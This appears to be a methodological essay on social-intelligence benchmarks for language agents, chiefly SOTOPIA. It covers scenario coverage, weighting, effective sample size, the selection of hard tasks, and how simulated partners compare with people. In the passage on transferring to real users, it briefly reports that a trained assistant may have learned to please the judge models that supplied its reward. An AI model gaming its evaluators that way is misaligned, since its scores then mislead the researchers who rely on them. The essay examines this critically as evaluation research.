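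### Whether scripts give a wider range of goals

Mou and colleagues object that designing scenarios from the top down, by deciding in advance what to include, produces "a narrow set of common scenarios and goals", such as persuasion and collaboration. They call their own method bottom-up because it starts from scripts.

The simulated town supports their objection, because all five kinds of task involve getting other people to come somewhere, take part in something or do a favour. Nobody has to comfort a friend, apologise or end a relationship. AgentSense includes goals such as building a relationship, belonging to a group and resolving a conflict, and many of its characters have more than one goal.

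But its goals are less bottom-up than its plots. The prompt used to extract each character's goals with GPT-4o listed seven categories into which goals typically fall, such as exchanging information, cooperating and competing. Mou and colleagues later sorted the goals into eight types, nearly the same list but with information exchange split into getting and giving, so it is not surprising that all eight appear. A goal that fitted none of the listed categories, such as being left alone, may have been missed or forced into the closest one. Asking GPT-4o for the goals without a list and sorting them afterwards would be a fairer test of what the scripts contain.

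The scenarios are also spread unevenly across settings. About 54% take place in private ones, such as homes, 37% in places such as schools and offices, and only 9% in wider public life, including public spaces and online platforms. This mix may suit a test of friendship better than a test of customer service or politics.

The researchers grouped the goals using a theory by the psychologist Clayton Alderfer, which divides human needs into existence, relatedness and growth. They count getting and giving information as existence needs, a category they compare to physical needs and safety, so finding out about Monica's gym course would belong there. Cooperation, competition and conflict resolution count as growth. Higher-level goals are generally rarer in the set, which they say reflects real life, but they cite no data on how often people have such goals. The frequencies could equally reflect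 what happens in two sitcoms, or which goals GPT-4o tends to identify in a script.

A top-down design can produce a more even set. SocialEval has between 25 and 29 scripts for each of five kinds of situation, and 10 each for induction and conflict. It leaves out withdrawal, for example, but a top-down design makes such gaps easy to see. The uneven distribution in AgentSense also affects the overall score. Models did worst at competition and conflict resolution, which are both among the rarer growth goals, so their average would probably be lower if every type of goal counted equally.

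## Which social situations the scenario sets cover

More than half of AgentSense's scenes come from two sitcoms, and a third of SOTOPIA's scenarios are second-hand sales or searches for a mutual friend. Whether this is a problem depends on which situations a tester wants the scores to represent.

### Coverage of what?

The situations a scenario set should cover depend on what the tester wants to learn. One tester might want to know how a model handles everyday situations, most of which are small, such as deciding who cooks or asking a colleague to resend a file. A company choosing an agent for a job needs the situations that come up in that job. An agent that handles refunds, for example, talks mostly to annoyed strangers, not friends. A safety team may care most about rare situations that can end very badly, such as a conversation in which someone hints at suicide.

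No single set serves all these purposes well. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains such a hint. A random sample of 90 conversations would have only about a 0.9% chance of including one, so a set that perfectly represented ordinary conversation would almost certainly miss it. The safety team therefore has to look for rare cases deliberately, which makes the average score on its set a poor guide to how an agent behaves in ordinary conversation.

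SOTOPIA seems to come closest to covering everyday interactions. Zhou and colleagues describe the 60 scenarios that GPT-4 wrote freely as focusing on "general daily-life social interactions". But researchers also use SOTOPIA scores as evidence about agents that work for people. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reach its goals without wasting words, so that agents would take up less of people's time, and tested it on SOTOPIA. In those tests, the model plays a person who wants something, such as a blanket or a dresser, rather than an assistant acting for that person. Better scores are some evidence that the training would help an assistant too, but scenarios drawn from assistants' actual conversations would provide stronger evidence.

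### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Someone who tests 200 students on one laboratory task can generalise to other students but not to other tasks, because the sample contains only one task. In a 1944 study, Brunswik had a student stop at irregular times during her ordinary day and estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This gave him a sample of the objects she saw in daily life rather than a set chosen to suit the experimenter.

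The same method would work for social situations. Researchers could message several hundred people at random times for a week and ask who they are with, what each person wants and what depends on the outcome. If 3% of the replies described bargaining over a price, a representative set of 90 scenarios would include about three with such bargaining.

SOTOPIA also sampled at random, but from datasets. A random sample from Social Chemistry 101 represents, at best, the situations in that dataset, whose sources include Reddit confessions and letters to an advice columnist. It can't represent the disagreements of people who never write such posts or letters.

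*Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021) comes a little closer to Brunswik's method. Its descriptions of meetings draw on what users reported in an earlier study. The researchers then combined features such as the setting, who arranged the meeting, how often the people meet and whether the user expects to give or receive help. Combining features easily produces variety, but unless someone weights the combinations by how often they occur, rare ones appear as often as common ones.

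### Two ways to describe a situation

Without a sample, a taxonomy of situations can at least show what a scenario set leaves out. In 2014, John Rauthmann and colleagues introduced DIAMONDS, a taxonomy that rates situations on eight qualities, including duty and sociality.

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick the response that a particular fictional character would give. Experts drafted its 64 scenarios with DIAMONDS in mind, eight for each of eight stages of life between the ages of 6 and 50, and Claude Opus 4.6 expanded the drafts. Two psychology researchers then audited the scenarios by rating every one on each DIAMONDS quality from 1 (not present) to 7 (strongly present).

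| Quality | What a high rating means | Scenarios rated 1 or 2 | Scenarios rated 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | There is work to do or an obligation to meet | 20 | 29 |
| Intellect | The situation calls for reasoning or learning | 11 | 21 |
| Adversity | Someone faces threats, blame or obstruction | 13 | 36 |
| Mating | There are romantic or sexual cues | 56 | 7 |
| Positivity | The situation is pleasant or rewarding | 49 | 4 |
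| Negativity | The situation causes stress, frustration or sadness | 1 | 62 |
| Deception | Someone may be lying or hiding something | 17 | 28 |
| Sociality | People can talk and form relationships | 11 | 29 |

Nearly all the scenarios are stressful, and only four are clearly pleasant. In one stressful scenario, a schoolchild is about to present a group project when a teammate arrives without the project's model, which is still on a bus, and begs the child to blame the cleaners. Peng and colleagues say the imbalance is intentional, because many of their scenarios centre on conflict or adversity. That may suit a test of whether language models can tell characters apart, since different people might well react differently to the teammate's request. But the scores can't show much about how a language model would behave in pleasant situations, such as a birthday party.

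The audit also shows why finished scenarios are worth rating. *HumanLLM* (2026), a benchmark of how well models reproduce human psychological patterns, uses DIAMONDS earlier, when the scenarios are written. For each combination of patterns, a model writes three scenarios: two that each emphasise a randomly chosen DIAMONDS quality and one with no such instruction. This should spread the scenarios across the eight qualities, but an instruction to emphasise positivity doesn't guarantee a pleasant scenario. Random choice also makes romance as likely to be emphasised as duty, although the two probably aren't equally common in most people's lives.

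DIAMONDS describes what a situation is like for the people in it, but not how their interests fit together. Interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed from the late 1950s on, is more useful for that. It classifies situations by how much each person's outcome depends on the other, whether one has more power, how far their interests conflict, whether current choices affect later dealings, and how much each knows about what the other wants.

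In the blanket scenario, William has the blanket, so Mia depends on him more than he depends on her. Their immediate interests conflict, but they still have to get along in the morning, and neither knows the other's goal. A buyer and seller on Craigslist also have conflicting interests and hidden goals, but either can walk away and they may never meet again. Unlike the buyer, Mia therefore has a reason to protect the relationship. A scenario set made up entirely of sales would leave out situations like hers, even if the items for sale varied widely.

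### An audit of SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios

Zhou and colleagues list six types of interaction in their scenarios: negotiation, exchange, competition, collaboration, accommodation and persuasion. They don't report the number of scenarios by type, relationship, power or stakes. The scenario file in *sotopia-space*, a web application from CMU-LTI, the institute behind SOTOPIA, is only 94 kilobytes, so two raters could probably read and classify all the scenarios in a day or two.

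The published design and examples already support a partial audit.

| Feature | What the design and examples include | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Relatives, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances, strangers | No separate type for colleagues, classmates, neighbours or landlords |
| Conflict of interest | Mostly one disagreement to settle together; opposed interests in sales; shared interests in searches | Disputes over several issues; breaks that one person can make alone |
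| Power | Sometimes one character has what the other wants | Rank, such as between a manager and an employee |
| Setting | Camping, a road trip, a party, a video call, a patio sale, a company in trouble | Hospitals, courts and government offices don't appear among the examples |
| Stakes | A night's warmth, a choice of music, a few thousand dollars for a car, a friend's confession | Mostly modest; few examples in which someone could lose a home or a job |

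Zhou and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate their method or results, so the rows on setting and stakes may not describe the whole set.

They describe most of the scenarios as "fundamentally cooperative". The benchmark includes many disagreements, but these can also involve cooperation. William and Mia, for example, have to answer each other before they can settle anything, and both would lose from a ruined friendship. GPT-4's prompt also encouraged cooperation by asking for a disagreement that the two sides would resolve together. A model's low score for refusing to compromise may therefore not predict how well it would do in situations where refusing is right.

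Power is the clearest gap in SOTOPIA's coverage. Its relationship types don't include rank, and its guideline advised against mentioning occupations in the scenario description. Two characters labelled as relatives, for example, could be a mother and her adult daughter or a pair of cousins. SOTOPIA gives each relationship a single label, whereas the 2021 study of support agents uses nine features, including the other person's place in a hierarchy, how long the two have known each other, how often they are in contact and how formal they are. *SI-Bench* does cover power, making it one of the two basic tensions in its classification of difficult conversations, along with uncertainty about what the other person means.

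The number of scenarios for each relationship type also limits how researchers can use the set. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* needed equal numbers for every type, so it used a model to write new scenarios, with existing ones as examples, until each type had 41. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), a system for running larger social simulations, lets researchers restrict the characters' ages and occupations but keeps the same five relationship types.

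Every scenario in the set has exactly two people, so nobody can form an alliance, mediate a quarrel or show off to an audience. Each goal stays fixed for one short episode, although people's goals keep changing in real life, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. All characters are between 21 and 63, so the set includes no children or elderly people. Zhou and colleagues list the released data as English only, so it can't test, for example, the choice between formal and informal words for "you".

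Later benchmarks remove some of these limits but often add others. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) uses groups of three to five agents and has 20 scenarios for each of eight sectors, such as healthcare, defence and finance. But all 160 scenarios test how agents manage private information, so none requires an agent to comfort a friend or end a relationship.

A benchmark's rules for rejecting scenarios can also narrow its coverage. *SocialArena* excludes content that might distress participants and requires any conflict to have an objective basis, such as a deadline or a shortage. Except in fictional worlds, the conflict must also involve something the characters deeply care about. A hint at suicide might be too distressing, and a squabble over a blender at 5am might be too trivial. A conflict between two colleagues who simply dislike each other would have no objective basis. Each rule is a sensible way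 to keep out bad scenarios, but together they favour disputes that are serious, reasonable and not too upsetting, and many real disputes are not like that.

The phrase "90 SOTOPIA scenarios" can refer to different sets. *Resonant Minds* (2026), a paper on animated social characters, selects 90 scenarios, 15 for each of six interaction types, from a release that it describes as having over 150. A model's averages on this set and the original one aren't directly comparable, because the mix of situations may differ.

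### Measuring variety

SOTOPIA-TOM checked its scenarios for repetition using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It found little redundancy within or across sectors. This check helps catch near-copies, but it is weak evidence of social variety. A nurse deciding whether to share a patient's record and a banker deciding whether to share a client's would get quite different embeddings, even though they face much the same problem.

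*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage by what an agent has to do. It studies customer-service agents that use software tools, for example to search for a flight or cancel a booking. Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls that leads to the right result. A benchmark has good coverage if these sequences differ in structure and reflect common patterns of use rather than odd combinations of calls. Two tasks with the same sequence count as near-duplicates, even if one customer is flying to a wedding and the other to a funeral.

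One of the measures Keren and colleagues use is the edit distance between sequences, or how many tools someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Replacing a tool with one that does a similar job counts as 0.33, replacing it with another of the same general type counts as 0.66, and any other change counts as 1. They also measure the share of runs of consecutive tools that are distinct, using runs of two to six tools. For example, the sequences search–book–pay and search–book–cancel contain four runs of two tools, three of them distinct, so the share is 0.75.

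They then built a new benchmark. For each of three kinds of customer service, they generated about 2,000 plausible sequences, grouped similar ones and wrote a task for the most central sequence in each group. The average edit distance was up to 124% higher than in the original benchmark, and the share of distinct runs was up to 111% higher.

Counting distinct sequences and averaging the edit distance between sequences can give different results. When Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna directly for 100 airline sequences, only 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from their own method. The share of distinct runs was 0.49 against 0.84, but the average edit distances were almost the same, at 3.34 and 3.51. An average distance can stay high when a set consists of a few very different sequences, each repeated many times, as it might in a set of social scenarios with twenty blanket disputes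 and twenty car sales.

The method can't be applied directly to conversations because they have no reference sequence. The nearest equivalent would be the moves in successful episodes, such as asking, refusing, making an offer or leaving. But a model that answers every disagreement with a polite compromise would make very different scenarios look alike, so the episodes would have to come from several models and preferably some people.

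A varied set of tasks can still be unrepresentative. Keren and colleagues want tasks to reflect common patterns, and choosing central sequences helps to avoid strange ones. But their candidate sequences came from a statistical model that learned from existing tasks and a language model's judgments of plausibility, not from records of what customers ask for. A set can therefore score well on both variety and centrality without matching how often customers make each kind of request.

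### Source quotas as hidden weights

A plain average over scenarios weights each source by its share of the set. In SOTOPIA, the 60 freely written scenarios make up two-thirds of the average and the 30 template ones make up a third. Zhou and colleagues give no reason for this split, which may reflect how many items they chose to take from each dataset.

The split can decide which model comes first. The goal scores in this example are invented:

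| Model | 60 freely written scenarios | 30 template scenarios | Average over all 90 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 8.00 | 7.50 |
| B | 8 | 7.5 | 7.83 | 7.75 |

Model A scores higher than Model B on the usual average, but lower if the two groups of scenarios count equally. Neither weighting is correct in general. A leads whenever the freely written scenarios have more than 60% of the weight, and SOTOPIA gives them two-thirds, which is only slightly more. A company that wants an agent to buy used office furniture should prefer B, while someone building a character for a game about flatmates should probably prefer A.

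Using equal numbers of scenarios doesn't solve the problem, because equal weighting is also a choice. Resonant Minds has 15 scenarios per interaction type, which gives competition as much weight as collaboration. The simplest remedy is to report scores for each group and let readers apply their own weights. Grouping scenarios by social problem would be more useful for this than grouping them by source. For instance, Deal or No Deal is a bargaining dataset, but its ten scenarios are among the 60 freely written ones.

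### How many situations 450 tasks amount to

SOTOPIA plays each scenario with five pairs of characters. If the two goals in a scenario are hard to reconcile, all five pairs will probably struggle, so the fifth pair adds less information than a new scenario would.

Let r be the correlation between a model's scores on two tasks from the same scenario. The average over all 450 tasks is then about as precise as an average over this many independent tasks:

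effective number = 450 / (1 + 4r)

The 4 is there because each task shares its scenario with four others. If r is 0, differences in score come entirely from the characters, and the effective number of tasks is 450. It falls to about 321 at r = 0.1 and 150 at r = 0.5. If r is 1, all five character pairs in a scenario always get the same score, so the effective number is 90, the number of scenarios.

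Repeating tasks adds episodes but doesn't add social situations. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* ran each task twice with GPT-4o as the partner, so that each side could speak first. This removed any advantage from speaking first and gave 900 episodes, all from 90 scenarios.

Gong and colleagues handle the problem by resampling whole scenarios. They draw 90 scenarios at random from the 90, allowing repeats and keeping each one's five tasks together, then recalculate the average. They do this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Because the 673 questions in HEART-Bench share 64 scenarios, Peng and colleagues treat them in a similar way.

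The model that Gong and colleagues trained had an average goal score of 5.61, with a range of 5.13 to 6.09. This range is too wide for 450 independent tasks. Read as a 95% confidence interval, it implies a standard error of about 0.245, which would require independent scores to have a standard deviation of about 5.2 (0.245 × √450). Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation above 5, so the tasks within a scenario must be correlated.

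The estimated correlation depends on the actual standard deviation, which Gong and colleagues don't report. If it was 3 points, the effective number is (3/0.245)², or about 150, which corresponds to r = 0.5. If it was 4 points, the effective number is about 267 and r is about 0.17. Neither estimate accounts for the reuse of the 40 characters across scenarios, which could reduce the effective number further.

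Comparisons between two models can be more precise than this suggests, because both play the same tasks and a hard scenario lowers both scores. In the study by Gong and colleagues, the strongest rival method averaged 5.28, with a range of 4.77 to 5.79 that overlaps heavily with the range for their own model. When they resampled the differences between the two, their model led by 0.34, with a range of 0.03 to 0.65. This is fairly good evidence that their model was better on scenarios of this kind, though not by much.

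### How SOTOPIA-hard selects its tasks

SOTOPIA-hard consists of the 20 tasks with the largest gap between the high estimate for any model (the average plus three standard deviations) and the low estimate for GPT-4 (its average minus three standard deviations). Zhou and colleagues kept both estimates within the limits of the scale.

Suppose that all the models perform identically, and take two invented tasks with scores from 0 to 10:

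| Average score | Standard deviation | High estimate | Low estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

Under the rule, the first task counts as much harder, although every model does better on it. When models perform alike and the estimates stay within the scale, the gap is six standard deviations, whatever the average score. A task on which every model reliably scores 2 out of 10 could therefore be left out of the hard set.

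Tasks on which every model does poorly can't show which model is more skilled, and their goals may be impossible to reach, so there is reason to leave them out. But doing so could also remove the kind of task needed to test later models, because all four models in the original experiment dated from 2023 and may have lacked the same skills.

The rule may also pick out tasks that depend heavily on the partner. Each model played each task with several partner models, and Zhou and colleagues found that weak partners lowered the scores of strong models. If a task only works when both sides answer questions, GPT-4's scores will vary a lot between partners, and the larger standard deviation makes the task look harder.

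On the 20 selected tasks, GPT-4 averaged a goal score of 4.85 when it talked to people. People averaged 5.95 when they talked to GPT-4 and 6.15 when they talked to each other. The comparison favours people because the researchers chose tasks that were hard for GPT-4. Tasks chosen because they were hard for people might have given the opposite result.

Later papers use the name SOTOPIA-hard for a larger set than the 20 tasks in Zhou and colleagues' paper. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), from an overlapping team, describes it as 14 of the 90 scenarios. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) describes it as the 70 tasks on which GPT-4 did worst and credits that selection to Zhou and colleagues, who used a different rule. Gong and colleagues also use 70 tasks, made by playing each of the 14 scenarios with all five pairs of characters.

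Most likely, the original 20 tasks came from 14 scenarios, and later researchers added the remaining pairs for each one. If so, 50 of the 70 tasks count as hard only because they share a scenario with a task that met the rule. This may be reasonable, since hard tasks seem to cluster by scenario. Twenty tasks drawn at random from the 450 would come from about 18 scenarios on average, rather than 14.

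The larger set still seems harder than the rest of SOTOPIA, at least for small models. All eight methods in Gong and colleagues' main comparison had lower goal scores on it than on the full benchmark. Their untrained starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 3.46 on the hard tasks and 4.33 on the full benchmark. But the eight results aren't independent, because seven of the methods use that model and all of them were tested on the same 14 scenarios.

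With so few scenarios, differences between models are hard to establish. Training raised the model's goal score by 1.28 on the full benchmark (range 0.95 to 1.63) and by 0.91 on the hard tasks, where the range included zero (−0.04 to 1.94). Gong and colleagues also compared their final model with eight alternatives, including two partial versions of their own method. The ranges for all eight differences were above zero on the full benchmark, two of them only just, but only two were above zero on the hard tasks. Adding more pairs of characters would hardly help, because if r is 0.5, the 70 hard tasks are equivalent to about 23 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of pairs could not raise that above 28.

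## How realistic the scenarios and partners are

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes a SOTOPIA scenario with two friends on a road trip. Naomi has driven for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to keep resting. The scenario seems realistic, since friends do have this conversation. But a person who plays Naomi at a keyboard isn't tired, and a model that persuades a simulated Lena to drive may fail with a real passenger who has just woken up.

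### Three claims about realism

A scenario can be called realistic because the situation could happen, because people placed in it behave as they would in life, or because a model's behaviour in it predicts its behaviour with real people. A scenario can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Whether a situation could happen is the easiest part of realism to check. Independent raters can judge how plausible it is or report whether they have been in a similar one. For SOTOPIA, only its authors seem to have checked this.

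To show that people behave in a scenario as they would in life, researchers need to compare real interactions with acted ones. They could record people selling their own furniture, write a scenario from each sale, and have other people act it out. The scenarios would pass if the actors made similar opening offers to the real buyers and sellers, conceded about as much, and walked away about as often. A plausibility rating can't replace this comparison, because people are often wrong about what they would do. In Persuasion for Good, for example, some people made promises they didn't keep.

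To find out whether a benchmark predicts how models perform with real people, researchers have to test the same models both in its scenarios and with people who have something at stake. An unrealistic test can still predict well. An eye chart, for example, is a fair guide to who can read a road sign, even though people don't read rows of unrelated letters in daily life. Anyone who wants to use a model with people needs evidence of prediction most, and there is very little of it.

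### SOTOPIA's comparison with people

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues had people play the 20 tasks in SOTOPIA-hard. They collected 20 conversations between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. The players didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model. These are the average scores from the GPT-4 judge:

| Player | Partner | Goal score | Believability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 6.15 | 9.10 |
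| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 9.15 |
| GPT-4 | Person | 4.85 | 9.25 |

Both human goal scores were significantly higher than GPT-4's, though the choice of tasks favoured people. People used 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 used 45.5. GPT-4 restated what its partner had said before answering, which probably explains some of the extra length.

GPT-4 and people also bargained differently. As a buyer with a target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at that price, so further bargaining could only raise the price above its target. People opened lower, at $400 for example, and often settled below $454. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people tended to hold out for their own choice.

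But the people were acting too. They didn't have to listen to the music or pay for anything, and the researchers had given them their goals. Someone who is given a goal in an experiment may treat reaching it as the whole task. In a real car, the same person might let a friend choose the music because the friendship matters more. Some of the persistence that helped people reach their goals may therefore have come from role-playing. Because both people and GPT-4 were playing roles, the study can't show how either would behave if the outcome had real consequences for them.

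Oddly, real people also scored no higher than GPT-4 on believability, which measures whether a player acts naturally and in character. The people may have paid less attention to their characters' profiles than GPT-4 did. The judge's scores may also be inaccurate, since its believability scores for human players correlated with human ratings at only 0.27. In either case, a high believability score is weak evidence that a conversation resembles a real one.

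Another reason for doubt is that the GPT-4 judge in *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* overlooked characters who repeated themselves, stated their private goals word for word, or kept talking after both had achieved their goals. The researchers added a checklist of eight such faults and deducted five points from the believability score for each, so two faults reduce any score to zero.

No one seems to have directly repeated the 2023 human study with models from 2025 or 2026. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still cites the original result. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* compared people with somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but it tested memory over a long series of episodes, which is a different task.

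Newer scores on the hard tasks are difficult to compare with the earlier human scores. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports averages of 6.97 for GPT-4o and 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1, both above the 6.15 that people scored with each other. But these models talked to GPT-4o, not to people, and later papers generally use a larger set of hard tasks. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 5.90, almost the same as people who played with GPT-4 in 2023. An easier partner or a different mix of tasks is a more likely explanation for that score than human social skills in a small model.

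### One writer or two agents

Naomi and Lena each have to find out what the other wants, whereas a single model that writes both parts has that information from the start. Zhou, Su and colleagues tested how much this matters by running SOTOPIA's 450 tasks in three ways with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, two models of the time.

In the most realistic version, two copies of a model took turns, and each saw only its own goal and whatever its character would know about the other. In another, the copies still took turns but could also read each other's goals and secrets. In the last, one model received all the information and wrote the whole conversation at once. GPT-4 judged the results.

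| Version | GPT-3.5 goal score | Mixtral goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two agents that see each other's information | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One writer for both characters | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Having one model write both parts raised GPT-3.5's score by 1.49 points, but only 0.50 of that came from seeing the other side's information. The rest came from controlling both characters, perhaps because a model writing both parts can produce a happy ending by making Lena agree to drive. For Mixtral, information accounted for 0.81 of a total gain of 0.91, so the two models seem to have had difficulty with different things.

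The version with shared information may also understate the value of knowing a partner's goal. In its prompt, which Zhou, Su and colleagues print in full, an agent sees both goals but is still told that its own goal is visible only to itself. Each agent could therefore know its partner's goal without knowing that the partner had the same access. Two people who have openly discussed their goals are in a better position.

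The overall scores don't reflect some strange behaviour. In one scenario, two strangers at a party, Donovan and Benjamin, try to find out if they share a friend. The scriptwriter has Donovan ask almost immediately about Jacob, who is the shared friend. In scripted conversations of this kind, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through on average, compared with 39% for agents with private information. In sales scenarios, 94% of scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of conversations between separate agents.

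Next, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and tested it again as a separate agent with private information. Its average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93. It now reached a deal in 93% of sales conversations, probably because it had learned to agree rather than to bargain. It hardly improved in searches. It copied the habit of naming a friend straight away but lacked the information to pick the right one, so it named Chris and then Demetrius, whom Benjamin didn't know.

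Scripts can still look more human than conversations between separate agents, even though a script's writer has information that neither person in a real conversation could have. Graduate students who compared the two found the scripts more natural. The scripts' 94% deal rate is also much closer to the 91% that pairs of people reached in the original CraigslistBargain game, although SOTOPIA's sellers have different targets.

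This matters for scenarios that state hidden goals outright. SOTOPIA states them but shows each goal only to the character who has it, so Lena still has to learn from Naomi how tired she is. If the shared description mentioned Naomi's exhaustion and Lena's wish to rest, scores would probably rise without any improvement in skill. The scenario text in AgentSense reveals hidden information in a similar way. Training on conversations from a single writer who knows both sides is also risky, because the model may learn shortcuts that work only with that knowledge.

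The study doesn't test what happens when a character's own goal is vague, because all three versions state it in full. In life, people often work out what they want while talking. Naomi might start by complaining about the drive, then realise she would be happy to continue if Lena stayed awake and talked to her.

### Simulated customers compared with people

Customer service offers better evidence on whether simulated partners behave like people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) described direct comparisons as scarce, but two large ones appeared in early 2026. Both use τ-bench, in which a customer with written instructions asks an agent for help with tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer.

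*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 recruited people with 31 language models at playing the customers in 165 tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

The simulated customers were more patient and more polite, and gave more information at once. A person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated customer would start with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. GPT-4o differed from people in several ways:

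| Share of the customer's turns | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The researchers counted these by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate.

Making a simulated customer more human is hard. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They also tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or behave like people. The agent did worse with these models than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions.

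SOTOPIA's partners may also be too easy to deal with, but the researchers warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social interaction. In the 2024 study's sales, separate GPT-3.5 agents often failed to reach a deal, which suggests the opposite problem. A customer and an airline's agent usually want the same booking fixed, while a buyer and a seller want different prices, so simulated partners could be too easy in the first setting and too stubborn in the second.

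*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study kept GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model that played the customer. Success on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an agent's score depends partly on which model plays the customer.

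The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer, ranging from never to always. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with GPT-4o, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-4o, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with these participants.

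Chance may explain part of the first difference. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. Chance is a less obvious explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%, but that level has only three tasks.

The results also depended on who took part. The tasks' simulated success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so they average 50%. The agent averaged 50.6% with white Americans who speak Standard American English, but only 39.4% with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The gap remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Simulated customers can therefore estimate the average success rate well for one group and poorly for another.

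In both studies, the human participants played customers and had no real flight to catch or order to return. The comparisons therefore show how models differ from people playing the same role. Real customers may be more impatient than both the models and the role-players.

### Transfer to real interaction

A stronger test is whether an agent that improves with simulated partners also improves with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this for help with writing. They trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, each in conversations with a different simulated user. Some of these users were models prompted to play a person, and another was the same kind of model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

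Next, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. At each turn, they picked the reply they preferred.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with a model of real users, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with a model of real users, against trained with a role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

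Practice with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made no detectable difference to people. Anyone who looked only at the simulated conversations would have expected a large improvement.

The judges may also be part of the reason. The same assistant's score also rose from 60.9 to 72.9 when it talked to the model of real users, but human participants still didn't prefer it. The judge models in that test had also supplied the reward during training, so the assistant may partly have learned to produce responses that they score highly. Research on SOTOPIA has a similar weakness when a method trains and tests agents with similar simulated partners and judges.

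Using a stronger model as the partner may not solve the problem. Suh and colleagues replaced their role-playing user with larger and newer models, but the resulting assistants were not significantly better on a test built from recorded conversations with real users. Using a larger model did help when the simulated user was trained on real users' messages. Giving role-playing users a variety of personalities also helped, but less than training them on real messages. For SOTOPIA, this suggests that recordings of how people refuse and haggle might be more useful than a newer partner model. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* includes an extra experiment with partners other than GPT-4o, but those partners are also models.

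The writing study is only a partial test of transfer for social scenarios, because participants and assistants had the same aim and nobody needed to persuade anyone. There seems to be no comparable test of whether current models that do well in role-played negotiation or persuasion also do well with people who have their own money or opinions at stake. Older results with the CraigslistBargain bots suggest they might not, since those bots learned to be stubborn with a simulated partner and then annoyed people.

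### Where the unrealistic features come from

Some of the artificiality comes from the source datasets. At the party, Donovan has a list of five friends, each with a hobby and an employer, because the MutualFriends game works that way. Few people search for a shared acquaintance by comparing hobbies and employers. The target prices in the sales scenarios also come from a game. Crowd-written events rarely include a reason to care about the outcome, which is a different problem.

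Rewriting adds other features, such as a single tidy disagreement and a clear goal for each character. Donovan's goal text even forbids him from simply listing his friends' names, which stops the search from becoming trivial but makes the conversation more like a parlour game.

The protocol affects every scenario, whatever its source. Because SOTOPIA's agents take strict turns, nobody can interrupt a 45-word reply. Agents also face no consequences for leaving. The standard prompt lets them leave because they are bored or have lost patience, but in real life Lena couldn't get out of a moving car, and she would have to face Naomi for the rest of the trip. Because there is no later episode, a favour can't be returned later, and a lie has no consequences once the conversation ends.

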